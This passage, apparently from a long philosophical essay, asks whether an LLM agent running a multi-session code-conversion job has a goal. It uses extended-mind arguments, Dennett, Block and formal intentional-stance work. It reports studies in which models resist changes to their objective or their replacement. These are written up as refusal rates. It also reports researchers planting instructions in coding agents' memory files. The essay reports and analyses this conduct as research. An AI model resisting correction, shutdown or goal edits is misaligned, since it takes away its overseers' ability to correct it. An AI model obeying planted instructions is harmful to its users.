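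Statelessness also rules out resistance in the ordinary sense. If a new agent had always had the original self-description and were given a copy of the same memory, it would receive the same text as the reverted agent and so give the same answers, apart from chance. Nobody would say that the new agent was resisting the reversal, since its self-description had never changed. The five tasks also asked only for advice, so they did not test whether the agent would try to restore the edited description.

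Tallam's experiment doesn't show how much the edit contributed to the residue. None of the four conditions gave the user's messages to an agent with the original description. Such an agent might have stored the same preferences and also scored about 5.4. If it had stored fewer, that would mean the edit had a lasting effect by changing what the agent stored. The experiment was also small, with five tasks and one family of models, and the judge was a model from that same family.

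Tallam followed it with a pilot that tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks. Software, rather than a judge, measured how far the meaning of each answer had moved from the control answer. After the reversal, the answers were on average still 78% (GPT-4o-mini) and 80% (Claude Haiku 4.5) as far from the control as they had been with the edit and the memory in place.

This result supports the first one less than it seems to, because the memory in the pilot was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers, written in advance and unrelated to the edit. It contained nothing from the edited period, so the remaining distance can't be left over from the edit. Adding 50 items of any kind to a prompt may change the answers. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't show that memory is the cause, and has designed a larger study to investigate this.

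### Repairing the record from what is left

Agents sometimes change their own records without being asked. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted unwanted instructions in the files that two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, use as guidance, then gave the agents ordinary tasks. The responses varied with the model and the instruction. In some runs the agent followed the planted text. In others, Claude Haiku 4.5 deleted an instruction, explaining that it contradicted another stored rule. Claude Opus 4.7 usually left that instruction in the file, but in one example it declined to follow it, reported it to the user and asked whether to delete it. GPT-5.2 moved a different planted instruction into a more prominent file.

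Haiku's deletion is a repair and Opus's question is an objection, but neither required memory of a clean version of the files, because the planted instructions were already there when the first session began. Haiku said it deleted the text because two files it could see disagreed, though Gadgil and colleagues warn that such explanations may not give the real cause. If somebody had changed both files consistently, Haiku would not have had this reason to delete anything. A cut from 200 modules to 150 also looks much less suspicious than the planted instructions did, so the frequency of repairs in this study is a poor guide to how often agents would repair the goal in the 200-module job.

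Designers can also build goal-keeping into the memory itself. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that stores each future objective with an identifier, an optional condition for acting on it, and references to the evidence that the user wants it. The system can add evidence later, but the objective stays fixed, and withdrawing it takes an explicit judgement. A note that 150 modules are enough would count as evidence that the user had withdrawn the objective of 200, which would remain pending until the model judged that the user had done so. The goal-keeping hypothesis would predict this system's behaviour fairly well, and so would a component-level description that included the rule for changing objectives.

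Biologists had a similar dispute about wasps. The Australian mud wasp *Paralastor* digs a nest in the ground and builds a mud funnel over the entrance, with a stem about 3 cm high that curves over and ends in a downward-facing bell. The funnel seems to keep out parasitic wasps, which can't grip its smooth inside. W. H. Thorpe had proposed that wasps compare a growing nest with an inherited image of the finished one. Smith (1978), in *An Investigation of the Mechanisms Underlying Nest Construction in the Mud Wasp*, tested this by altering funnels while the wasps were away collecting mud.

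When Smith broke 12 nearly complete funnels back to earlier stages, all the wasps rebuilt them, one of them seven times. Someone who assumed that the wasps' goal was a finished nest would have predicted this. Smith then piled soil around unfinished funnels, which raised the ground and left less of the stem exposed. Wasps that were still building the stem added to it until it stood at about its usual height above the new ground. Wasps that had already begun the curve carried on as if the ground had not moved, and the bell hit the soil before they could complete it.

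Attributing the goal of a finished funnel to the wasps predicts that both groups would correct the height. A sequence of building rules predicts the difference between the groups, because the wasp lengthens the stem until it reaches a certain height, then builds the curve until the opening reaches a certain angle, and doesn't check the height again. *The significance of building behavior in the evolution of animal architecture* (Sugasawa and Pritchard, 2022), a review of animal building, describes rules of this form: when the structure is in state X, perform action Y.

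Smith also made holes in the necks of four almost complete funnels, and each wasp eventually built a second funnel over the hole. This is weaker evidence against a goal than the buried stems, because the wasps couldn't reach the hole to fill it. A fifth wasp, which had a narrower funnel and could brace its legs inside, repaired the damage. A funnel over the hole might also have kept parasites out. Sugasawa and Pritchard note that paper wasps are more flexible about when they move from one building stage to the next, so the rules for *Paralastor* may not apply to other wasps.

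A session that rebuilds a deleted checklist from the folder could be pursuing a goal or following a rule, as could a wasp that rebuilds a broken funnel. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by damaging module 57 after a session has ticked its line on the checklist. A system with the goal of 200 working modules would have a reason to fix the module as soon as its test failed. A planner that follows the rule "convert the first unticked module" would leave it until the checklist was complete and the failing test kept the harness running.

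### Asking the planner to approve a new goal

A planner can object to an edit only if it learns of the change and has some disposition to oppose it. It can learn of the change from the record, but the disposition depends partly on training. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five versions of each of five open models, each with a different answer to what "I" refers to: the weights, the running process, the model family, the objective or the preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues about what the model was and what would end it. The dialogues expressed no wishes, intentions or value judgements. The goal version learned that it was its objective, whatever that might be, and that it would end when no system pursued that objective.

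In the test, the model played a system that checks records. A proposed update would replace its objective with another that met the team's requirements equally well, and the operator left the decision to the model. Hao and Ho report that a model trained to identify with its goal rejected this update 8 percentage points more often than the untrained model. Their results for the individual models don't support that figure.

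| Rejected a new objective | gpt-oss | Muse | Qwen | DeepSeek | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 89% | 97% | 31% | 55% | 72% | 69% |
| Identifies with its goal | 29% | 94% | 58% | 100% | 65% | 69% |
| Identifies with the running process | 55% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 75% | 85% |
| Identifies with the model family | 16% | 23% | 36% | 84% | 5% | 33% |

The untrained and goal-trained versions both averaged 69%, and the rate rose in only two of the five models. The 8-point figure matches the gap between the goal-trained versions and the other four kinds of trained version, which averaged 62%. The comparison with the untrained models also depends heavily on gpt-oss, which reached a decision in only 9 of 64 attempts before training. Without gpt-oss, the average rises from 64% before goal training to 79% after it.

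The full results are better evidence than the 8-point figure that training affects resistance. All versions received the same proposal, but the average rejection rate ranged from 33% for those that identified with the model family to 85% for those that identified with the running process. No one could have predicted this range from the record alone. Predictions based on the self-conceptions would also have been unreliable, since most people would expect the models that identified with their goal to defend it most.

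Hao and Ho also proposed shutting the model down, deleting its parameters and handing its work to another system. When the replacement was identical, the goal-trained versions approved in 95% of cases, compared with an average of 47% for the untrained models, which ranged from 0% for gpt-oss to 100% for Gemma. This fits the goal-trained versions' training, because an identical system would pursue the same objective and so nothing they identified with would end. When the replacement was an unrelated system with a different objective, the goal-trained versions' approval fell to 52%, compared with 58% for the untrained models.

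All of these results come from choices that models made in text scenarios, and another language model classified those choices. The models had no tools and no real system to protect, so declining an update did nothing to prevent one. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, so some of the differences may come from chance in training.

The scenarios also differ from an ordinary edit because the model is told about the change and asked to approve it. In the 200-module job, somebody changes the files while no model is running, and the next session may never learn that the objective changed. A model trained to identify with whatever objective it has would presumably identify with the one in the file. It could defend the old objective only after finding it, perhaps in the Git history or in a checklist that somebody forgot to shorten.

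## Where to draw the line around whatever has the goal

If someone shortens the objective of the 200-module job during the pause after module 120, it is unclear whose goal has changed. No planner's goal has changed, because no planner is running. The engineer who made the edit may still want a program that the client will accept. The answer depends on which parts we count as the thing with the goal, and there are at least four reasonable choices.

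### Four boundaries around one job

| What has the goal | The goal | How long it lasts | What this helps to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner | Do the task that the context sets | One session | What a session does when its module fails a test |
| The planner and its records | Convert every module that the objective covers | Until someone changes the records | That a fresh session, or another model, continues from module 121 |
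| The planner, records, harness and tests | Make every test pass | Until every test passes | That sessions keep opening if someone shortens the objective but leaves the old tests |
| The engineer | Deliver a program that the client accepts | Until the client accepts or cancels | That someone will restart a dead harness or rewrite the objective |

Each description works for only some questions. Suppose module 57 passes its test but fails on other inputs. Someone who draws the boundary around the harness and tests would correctly expect the harness to stop once all 200 tests pass. But only someone who considers the engineer would expect the job to start again a week later, after a user complains.

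Including the engineer can also change whether the goal-keeping hypothesis holds. If a colleague carelessly deletes 50 lines from the checklist, the planner may keep working from the shorter list, but the engineer might restore the lines from a backup. The engineer and the job together would then preserve a fixed goal, even if the planner and its files alone would not. Anyone who claims that "the system" keeps its goal therefore has to specify what the system includes.

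### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument for putting the files inside the boundary is about people. *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers, argues that a mind can include things outside the body. It starts from what is now called the parity principle, which is that if a part of the world does something we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, then it is part of the thinking. One of the paper's examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with a button and about 1,000 in the imagination. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, so turning it on the screen replaces turning it in the head.

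Clark and Chalmers then extended the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and also walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. They add a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inward but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street. He walks to 51st Street, and his belief about the museum's location differs from Otto's only because their notebooks contain different addresses.

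Two copies of the 200-module folder can reproduce this case. Both use the same model and prompt, but the objective, checklist and tests cover 200 modules in the first copy and 150 in the second. After module 150, the first continues and the second stops. On Clark and Chalmers' reasoning, the two systems have different goals, and that difference is entirely in the files.

The comparison is imperfect because Otto's notebook contains his belief about the address, while his desire to see the exhibition is in his head. In the 200-module job, the file corresponds to the desire. Clark and Chalmers barely discuss such cases, though they suggest that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals might hold an extended desire. Gertler, whose criticism also covers desires, separates their claim about processing from their more contentious claim about particular beliefs. A calculator that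 someone always carries is an example of processing. In the job, the tests would be closest to the calculator, and the objective file would be closest to a belief or desire.

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case clear. The next table applies them to an objective the planner never wrote and to checklist ticks from earlier sessions.

| Condition | Objective file, written by the engineer | Ticks, written by earlier sessions |
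|---|---|---|
| Constant availability: the subject rarely acts without consulting it when it matters | Met, because the fixed prompt sends every session to it | Met in the same way |
| Easy access | Met | Met |
| Automatic trust | Usually met, though a model may question an odd instruction | Usually met, though a session may rerun a test first |
| Past endorsement: the subject once consciously accepted the information and recorded it for that reason | Not met by any planner | Met at most if the earlier sessions count as the same subject |

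Clark and Chalmers allow for short gaps in availability. Otto keeps his beliefs when he showers without his notebook, and Inga keeps hers while she sleeps. The pause after module 120 resembles sleep if the harness will open another session. If nobody ever restarts the harness, the comparison fails because no subject remains that could use the file.

Whether a model automatically trusts its files depends on the model and the instruction. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, declined to follow an instruction that researchers had planted in its files, so under the automatic-trust condition the planted text was never part of its mind. A planner that trusted its files completely would meet this condition best but would also be the easiest for an intruder to redirect.

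Past endorsement is the condition that matters most for an edited goal. Clark and Chalmers doubt that belief requires it, because a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering with memory. They ask whether Otto believes information that somebody else has put in his notebook, and leave the question open. If past endorsement isn't required, the shortened objective becomes the system's goal as soon as the next planner is set to read and trust it. Requiring it excludes both the shortened objective and the original, because the engineer wrote both. A defender of the condition could include the engineer, who endorsed both versions, in the system. In Anthropic's 2025 design, the first session writes the feature list, so the list is closer to Otto's notebook, at least until another model takes over.

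Clark and Chalmers also appeal to simplicity. One could explain Otto's walk by his desire to go to the museum, his belief that the address is in the notebook, and the fact that the notebook contains "53rd Street". They consider this one step too many, because the notebook is a constant in Otto's life, as memory is in Inga's. A predictor can skip the same step during the first 120 sessions of the 200-module job, but after somebody edits the file, the step is useful because it explains why the behaviour changed. The simplicity argument for including a file is weaker when other people can rewrite it.

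### Coupled to a mind, or part of one

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind of inferring that a thing is part of a thinker because it interacts closely with the thinker. They call this the "coupling-constitution fallacy". Their opening joke, at Clark's expense, is that the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle make it contract, but they aren't part of the muscle. Likewise, an objective file could steer every session and still be only an input.

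Adams and Aizawa think that the nature of a process determines whether it is cognitive. They propose that cognition must involve non-derived content, meaning that doesn't come from a social convention. A community can agree that a yellow flag, rather than a white one, means surrender, but it can't agree on a meaning for the firing of certain neurons, since nobody knows how to pick out the right neurons. The objective file's meaning is conventional, like the flag's. English speakers give its sentence the meaning it has, and a team could agree that a tick means "tested" or merely "compiles".

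Their account might exclude the planner as well as the file. They argue that the evidence places cognition only in the brain, partly on the grounds that computers and other devices can't process language, recognise faces in varied conditions or drive cars. Computers now do all three, but it doesn't follow that a language model's internal states have non-derived content.

Chalmers, in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, replies that the charge of fallacy confuses the conclusion with the argument for it. The argument rests on parity and doesn't claim that coupling alone is enough. Otto's notebook counts because it does the job of a memory, whereas nerve cells don't do the job of a muscle. On derived content, Chalmers answers that the content of items in biological memory is also derived, since it comes from their relations to conscious states. Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution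 and the Cognitive Kind*, attributes much of the dispute to miscommunication but identifies a couple of real disagreements.

Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also reject the charge of fallacy, but they think it raises a good question about when cognition spreads across a coupled system. They argue that it does so only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means. If a ticked module turns out to be broken, the engineer probably has to answer for the tick, so this condition seems to favour a boundary that includes the engineer, or no extended mind at all.

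According to the objection Chalmers considers by far the strongest, the mind is whatever happens between perception and action, so anything a subject has to perceive is outside it. Chalmers contrasts Otto with Diva, a character of Clark's who loses the ability to divide after minor brain damage and regains it through an external silicon circuit connected to her brain. Even Adams and Aizawa accept that such a circuit could be part of her mind. The planner's objective file resembles Otto's notebook, because Otto has to look at the notebook, and the planner has to receive the file as input and issue commands to change it. A model with some of its layers running on a second computer would be closer to Diva's case. Chalmers would reply to the objection by dropping perception and action as the mind's boundary, because a notebook entry can explain behaviour in much the same way as an ordinary belief.

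A predictor doesn't need to settle whether the file is part of the system, because both sides accept the same causal facts. Someone who includes the file can reason that the system's goal is now 150 modules, while someone who excludes it can reason that the planner will read an objective of 150 modules and carry it out. If both assign the same probability to the system stopping after module 150, they get the same score. The choice of boundary affects the score only if it leads someone to overlook a part that affects the system's behavior, such as the harness that keeps opening sessions.

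### Does a system that finishes long jobs want anything?

AI researchers have had a similar argument about the word "want". *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) defines wanting "in the behaviorist sense" as bringing about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. The definition makes no claim about feelings or internal states. People wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might start talking about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

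Soares argues that wanting in this sense and the ability to do long tasks are more or less the same thing. Unexpected things keep happening, and a system that switched to a new target after each one would rarely reach its original target. That target needn't be the one people trained it for. Human desires once led reliably to having children, but the invention of birth control showed that people had never been aiming at reproduction itself. Soares worries that a system good at overcoming obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

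By this definition, the 200-module job has a goal to a modest degree, because it still converts the modules despite failed tests, crashes and a change of model.

Someone replying to *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks* on the Alignment Forum agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in this sense, but thought Soares had overstated the link with long tasks. In the wider discussion, critics pointed out that a model that can work out the best way to achieve X can usually do the same for Y. A person could finish a long project by asking the model for the next step toward X after every surprise, even though the model had no preference between X and Y. They argued that people could then change what the system "wants" by changing the prompt, whereas arguments about AI risk depend on wants that people can't control. One commenter gave the example of a chess program, which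 plans well but does nothing to stop a person from turning over the board.

Another participant suggested drawing one box around the model alone and a larger one around the model and its scaffold, or harness. The larger box's inputs and outputs might show a worrying want even if the smaller box's did not. In the 200-module job, the smaller box contains a planner that may work on 150 modules as readily as on 200. The larger box contains a system that continues after a crash toward whichever number is in the files. Soares and the critics can therefore both be right about this job, as long as each specifies which box they mean.

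A defender of Soares replied that a want which people can set through the prompt would be very safe but would still be a want. This part of the dispute is about the word "want". Experiments can test whether a new prompt changes the target, and in the trading simulations the result differed between models. A later review of Soares's post noted that a system could also have two wants. It might want to finish a long job but want even more to be helpful and act with integrity. It could then accept the owner's edit and still be persistent about everything else.

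Drexler (2025) argues the opposite in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, based on how AI systems come to exist. Evolution selects whole organisms that survive and reproduce, so self-preservation underlies everything else they do. AI developers select parameters, architectures and training methods that perform well on tasks, which doesn't directly reward a system for continuing to exist. Drexler concludes that the default is responsive agency, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone prompts it or gives it a role. Large applications often combine many models that each run for a brief task and then shut down. Long projects benefit from continuity of knowledge, but Drexler thinks they don't need a lasting self that tries to survive.

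The checklist in the 200-module job provides this kind of continuity, since it shows a new session which modules are done without giving it any stake in the earlier sessions. But Drexler also accepts that some systems will pursue goals or even protect themselves, possibly because of reinforcement learning, imitation of the human behaviour in the training data, or architectures that maintain a goal. Drexler calls this contingent agency because it depends on design choices that people can make differently. A script that keeps opening sessions until every test passes could be one of those choices.

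Boudry, citing Drexler, observes in *What Does AI Want?* that current AI systems will sit there forever if nobody asks them anything. That is true of the planner alone, but no person has to ask once the planner is connected to a harness that starts sessions automatically.

### Changing what an action does

The experiments on edited goals changed the stored instruction. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing the consequences of actions instead. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or way of choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that blocks a water pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

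Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. An experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, and runs enough trials for the mouse to learn this. Choosing right now gives

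0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

A mouse that switches to choosing left has adapted to the new effect of its action, so it counts as an agent.

For the planner, an engineer could change the project so that the program takes TypeScript files only from a new folder, and mention this in the prompt. A capable model would probably start saving its work there, but it is less clear whether this counts as adapting. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent once training has ended, because it can no longer change. A language model's weights are also fixed while it works, but it can read about the new folder, as a person could.

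The planner fails the test if the sentence about the folder is just another input, because its rule for turning inputs into actions hasn't changed, but it passes if the sentence is how it learns of a change in its situation, because then it has adapted. MacDermott and colleagues criticise the method on this point, because somebody has to label each variable by hand as a mechanism or an ordinary variable. The test also gives only a yes or no, while their measure gives a degree.

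The objective file fails more clearly. Suppose a new model misreads "no change in what the program does" as a ban on editing and converts nothing. The file now has a different effect, but its text stays the same, so it is like the rock. But the engineer would notice the problem and reword the sentence. Kenton and colleagues treat thermostats similarly. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat doesn't adapt, but designers who had known about the change would have built it differently. So they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, and by the same reasoning the file together with the engineer is an agent too.

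The method can also separate a goal from a means. If the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse went, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. In the 200-module job, the engineer could disconnect the tests from the modules, tell the planner about the change, and then introduce the new folder. If the planner still moved its files, it would be treating the converted program as a goal; otherwise, it would have been converting modules only to pass the tests.

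Even this result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the real goal is left out, their method will label the immediate causes of that goal as the goal. For example, if the variables include the test results but not the client's approval, passing the tests could appear to be the engineer's goal. Adding the client's approval would show that passing the tests is a means to it.

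The number of agents also depends on the level of detail. In one of their examples, a program called a critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and another called an actor uses those predictions to choose what to do. A detailed model contains two agents, one trying to predict accurately and one trying to do what the critic rates highest. A coarser model contains a single agent that tries to get the reward. Both models are accurate, but a diagram that treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly imply that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. The same mistake is possible with Rajasekaran's harness, which has a separate generator and evaluator. Someone who examined only the evaluator would see a model trying to grade accurately and might conclude that nothing in the system is trying to get the application built.

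## Whether successful prediction is enough to attribute a goal

An observer can attribute the goal of the 200-module job to the planner, to the planner and its files, or to the engineer, and often make the same predictions from each. Dennett thought that a goal could be both a tool for prediction and a fact about the system, though the matching predictions might suggest that none of the three attributions is literally true and the goal is only a convenient way of speaking.

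In *True Believers*, Dennett described two common views of belief. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, which is either in the person or not, and an outside observer can only make an educated guess. On the other, it is like having style or talent, and whether someone has it depends on the interests of the person asking. Dennett accepted part of each view. He held that belief is perfectly objective, but that people can detect it only by taking the intentional stance and confirm it only by checking how well the stance predicts behaviour. For him, a believer is a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way.

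Requiring predictions to be reliable rules out horoscopes. Dennett would have called people astrological systems if their lives had followed astrologers' predictions, but as far as anyone knows, there are no such people. The number of predictions matters too, because the intentional stance also works, in a small way, on thermostats, clams and lightning. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett argues that predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow" give us a reason to use the stance, even if each episode, taken separately, has a deeper explanation. There is less reason to use it on a thermostat, because a single mechanism explains everything the thermostat does.

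The 200-module job is more like the animal. The prediction "It will get through the list somehow" covers a restart after a crash, a repair after a failed test and a change of model, which have quite different causes. By Dennett's criterion, then, the planner with its records has a goal. Our predictions stay accurate if we take that goal to be finishing whatever the record currently specifies. They would fail if we assumed a lasting goal of 200 modules, because after a complete edit of the record the system would work toward 150 just as readily.

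### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. For example, listing the colour of every dot in a picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars and a few stray dots, a shorter description can say that there are ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, and then list the exceptions.

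The job's history passes this test. There are 200 × 199 × … × 81 possible orders in which to convert 120 of the 200 modules, so recording the actual order takes about 851 bits. The phrase "modules 1 to 120 in order" takes 200 bits even as plain text. But this description includes no goal. A goal helps compress the history only where the route varies, as it does after crashes and failed tests. The logarithmic score used to compare predictors measures nearly the same thing as compression, because an outcome that a predictor gave probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to record.

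Such a pattern can be real even when we know everything about its parts. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a simple rule switches each cell on or off at every tick, based on its current state and how many of its neighbours are on. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid perfectly. Yet a grid of around ten trillion cells could contain a computer that plays chess, and someone who recognised the computer could predict the grid's future far more quickly by looking for good chess moves. In the same way, the job can have a goal even though an engineer can read all of the harness code.

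### The demand for an inner cause

Many philosophers think a pattern in behaviour is not enough to attribute a belief or goal. Dennett's main example is Jerry Fodor, who would count beliefs as real only if the pattern also existed as structures in the brain, written in an inner language. Relatedly, Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and still process information so differently that only one of them is intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason at all.

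Block would accept that Martians were intelligent even if their minds worked on different engineering principles from human minds. His counterexample is a machine that does almost no processing. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of a fixed length, such as an hour. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It can converse as sensibly as a person, but Block thinks all the intelligence belongs to the programmers.

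A similar table could replace the planner in the 200-module job. It would list the language model's responses to every possible input, with their probabilities. Nobody could build it, because even for inputs of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would need about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ rows. But if it existed, the job would run as before, and every predictor would expect the same score as before. Dennett's criterion would give both versions of the job the same goal, whereas someone who shares Block's intuition would say that the table, at least, has no goal.

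*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. That reply is hard to use here because the table's behaviour matches the model's by construction, so any fault in that behaviour would count equally against the model.

The objective file seems to give the realist more than a mere pattern, because it is a particular object containing a meaningful sentence that the agent reads in every session before choosing a task. *AI Wellbeing* relies on similar facts when it attributes desires to language agents. If somebody changes "200" to "150" in the objective, and updates the checklist and tests to match, 50 modules stay in JavaScript. Only rephrasing the sentence should leave the work much the same.

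Dennett gives the example of a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which would draw a different crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The sign's meaning predicts the crowd better than its typeface does. Dennett thinks that finding a predictive pattern like this is already finding a causal power.

An experimenter can change the objective file and watch the behaviour change. A merely useful fiction doesn't have such effects, and some well-defined things aren't even useful. Dennett's "lost sock center" is the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, and it explains nothing.

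A realist can still question whether the file causes a particular action. The checklist and the tests contain much of the same information, so the job might continue to module 200 even if somebody deleted the objective. In the trading simulation, anyone who inferred Qwen3-235B's goal from its prompt after the takeover would have predicted the wrong purchases. Finding out whether a stored sentence guides behaviour therefore requires changing the sentence and observing what the system does.

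Another objection is that the file may be closer to a belief than to a desire. The planner reads in the file that somebody wants 200 modules converted, and it acts on this because it was trained to follow instructions. A recipe similarly helps to produce a cake without having a desire for one. On this account, the lasting desire is in the weights and is something like "follow the instructions", while the file only supplies the details. This fits the finding that different models acted differently on the same instructions.

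The lookup table is the hardest problem for anyone who attributes a goal because of the file's causal role. If the table replaced the model, the file would still affect every session exactly as it does now, so if that role were enough for a goal, the job would still have one. A realist who agrees with Block therefore has to set a requirement for whatever reads the file as well as for the file itself, and no experiment on the file can show whether the first requirement is met.

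### What the mathematics allows

McGregor and colleagues ask which goals would fit a system's outward behaviour, regardless of what is inside it. They assume that an observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer imagines a world for the system, which they call a teleo-environment. This world receives the system's actions and produces what the system senses, along with a success signal that the system never receives. The goal is to succeed at least once. If no other behaviour would have a higher probability of success in the imagined world, the observer may attribute that world to the system as its beliefs and goal.

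The goal and the believed environment must therefore be attributed together. Suppose the job stops after module 150. It may be aiming to do what the record specifies and believe that the record covers 150 modules. Or it may be aiming to have 200 modules in TypeScript and falsely believe that the last 50 already are. Stopping is the best action under either attribution. Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs would exclude the second, because the folder plainly contains 50 JavaScript files. The mathematical framework has no such rule, because it doesn't include the system's true environment.

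As mentioned earlier, every system has at least one such interpretation. In a world where success is impossible, for example, any behaviour is optimal. For a deterministic system, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, construct a world in which the system's actual behaviour is the only best one. As long as the system does exactly what it in fact does, success has a 3/4 chance of occurring at every step. After a single deviation, success never occurs again. The probability that a system which never deviates has succeeded by step *n* is

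1 − (1/4)ⁿ

This is already above 0.999 after five steps and approaches 1. Any other behaviour has some chance of failing forever. For the job, the attribution would be that the system believes it will lose everything unless it issues exactly these commands in this order. Block's table gets an equally good attribution. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such beliefs will rarely, if ever, help explain a real agent, but they acknowledge that their framework cannot yet rank attributions.

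Dennett's idea of compression gives a way to rank goal attributions. Describing the world in which every deviation is fatal requires listing the system's complete behaviour, so the description is no shorter than the behaviour itself. "It finishes whatever the record specifies" is short and still predicts a great deal. So although the theorem shows that finding a goal that fits is no evidence that the system is special, it doesn't show that all attributions are equally good.

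Only deterministic behaviour can be uniquely optimal when there are no limits on memory. This matters for the planner because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If sessions open with module 121 half the time and module 122 the other half, any goal that makes this behaviour optimal must be served equally well by either opening, so it can't explain why the split is even.

Interpretations are also rarely unique, and the alternatives can be very different from one another. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. In classical decision theory, too, the possible descriptions of someone's preferences differ only by fairly simple conversions. McGregor and colleagues found no such simple relation among the goals that fit a system's behaviour. For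 example, wanting all tests to pass and wanting a correct program both fit the first 120 sessions, but no simple conversion turns one goal into the other.

### Beliefs that don't update

McGregor and colleagues prove that, when memory is unlimited, an observer who has attributed beliefs to a system can keep those beliefs up to date as the system acts. After each step, the observer applies Bayes' rule to what the system did and sensed, and also assumes that success hasn't happened yet. This assumption can't lead to worse choices, because nothing the system does matters once success has occurred. The system's behaviour is still optimal under the updated attribution.

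Limits on memory can break this result. In a version of a well-known puzzle, a driver wants to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits but can't remember whether any have gone by. The driver has to use the same probability *p* of continuing at every exit. Success requires continuing once and then turning off, so its probability is

*p*(1 − *p*)

The best choice is *p* = 1/2, which succeeds a quarter of the time. If the driver passes the first exit, an observer who updates the beliefs they attribute to the driver will conclude that the next exit is the right one and predict that the driver will certainly take it, but the driver still takes it only half the time.

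The usual updating can also fail without the random choice. McGregor and colleagues give the example of a machine that stores only its latest input. To succeed, it has to make a special opening move and then copy each input it receives, but it has one memory state too few to do both perfectly.

A stateless planner is in the same position as the absent-minded driver whenever the record omits something that matters. Suppose module 130 won't convert because a server is down, and the right course is to retry once and then report the fault. If failed sessions leave no trace, the planner sees the same folder in the second session as in the first. Its best strategy is to retry with probability 1/2, which follows the right course a quarter of the time. With one line in the log, such as "tried once, server down", it could follow the right course every time. An observer may then attribute a belief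 that lasts from one session to the next, but that belief belongs to the planner and its log together.

### Consistency as a different test

Biehl and Virgo check whether a system's internal changes are consistent with beliefs and a goal, rather than comparing predictions. When an input moves the system to a new state, the belief assigned to that state has to follow from the old belief and the input by Bayes' rule. The output also has to be the best action for the current belief and goal.

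For the 200-module job, the result depends on whether the system includes the records. If the system is only the planner, and the planner carries nothing over, its state depends only on what it has just read. The belief assigned to that state has to follow from Bayes' rule whatever the planner believed before, which is possible only if the folder makes all the earlier beliefs irrelevant. If the system includes the records, its state changes with every tick, and its belief about how many modules are finished can change from 120 to 121.

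Biehl and Virgo emphasise that consistent beliefs needn't be correct. If a session ticks off module 57 although the module is broken, the belief attributed to the system is false, but it is still consistent with a picture of the world in which a tick always means a working module.

The consistency test partly meets the realist's demand, because a system needs more than the right output to pass. In practice, though, the test is very strict. Biehl and Virgo leave approximate updating for other work, and no language model is likely to follow Bayes' rule exactly. The test also wouldn't exclude a lookup table, because it examines the inside of a system without requiring the kind of processing that Block thinks is missing. The whole conversation so far could count as the internal state of Block's machine, and an interpreter could assign to each conversation the belief that Bayes' rule would produce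 by the end of it. If the stored replies were the best ones for some goal, the machine would pass.

### Equal predictions, different goals

Failed predictions can rule out an attribution. Dennett imagines someone defending a failed interpretation by claiming that a woman thought her gun was unloaded because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. Claiming that the job still wants 200 modules but believes the last 50 are finished is the same sort of defence.

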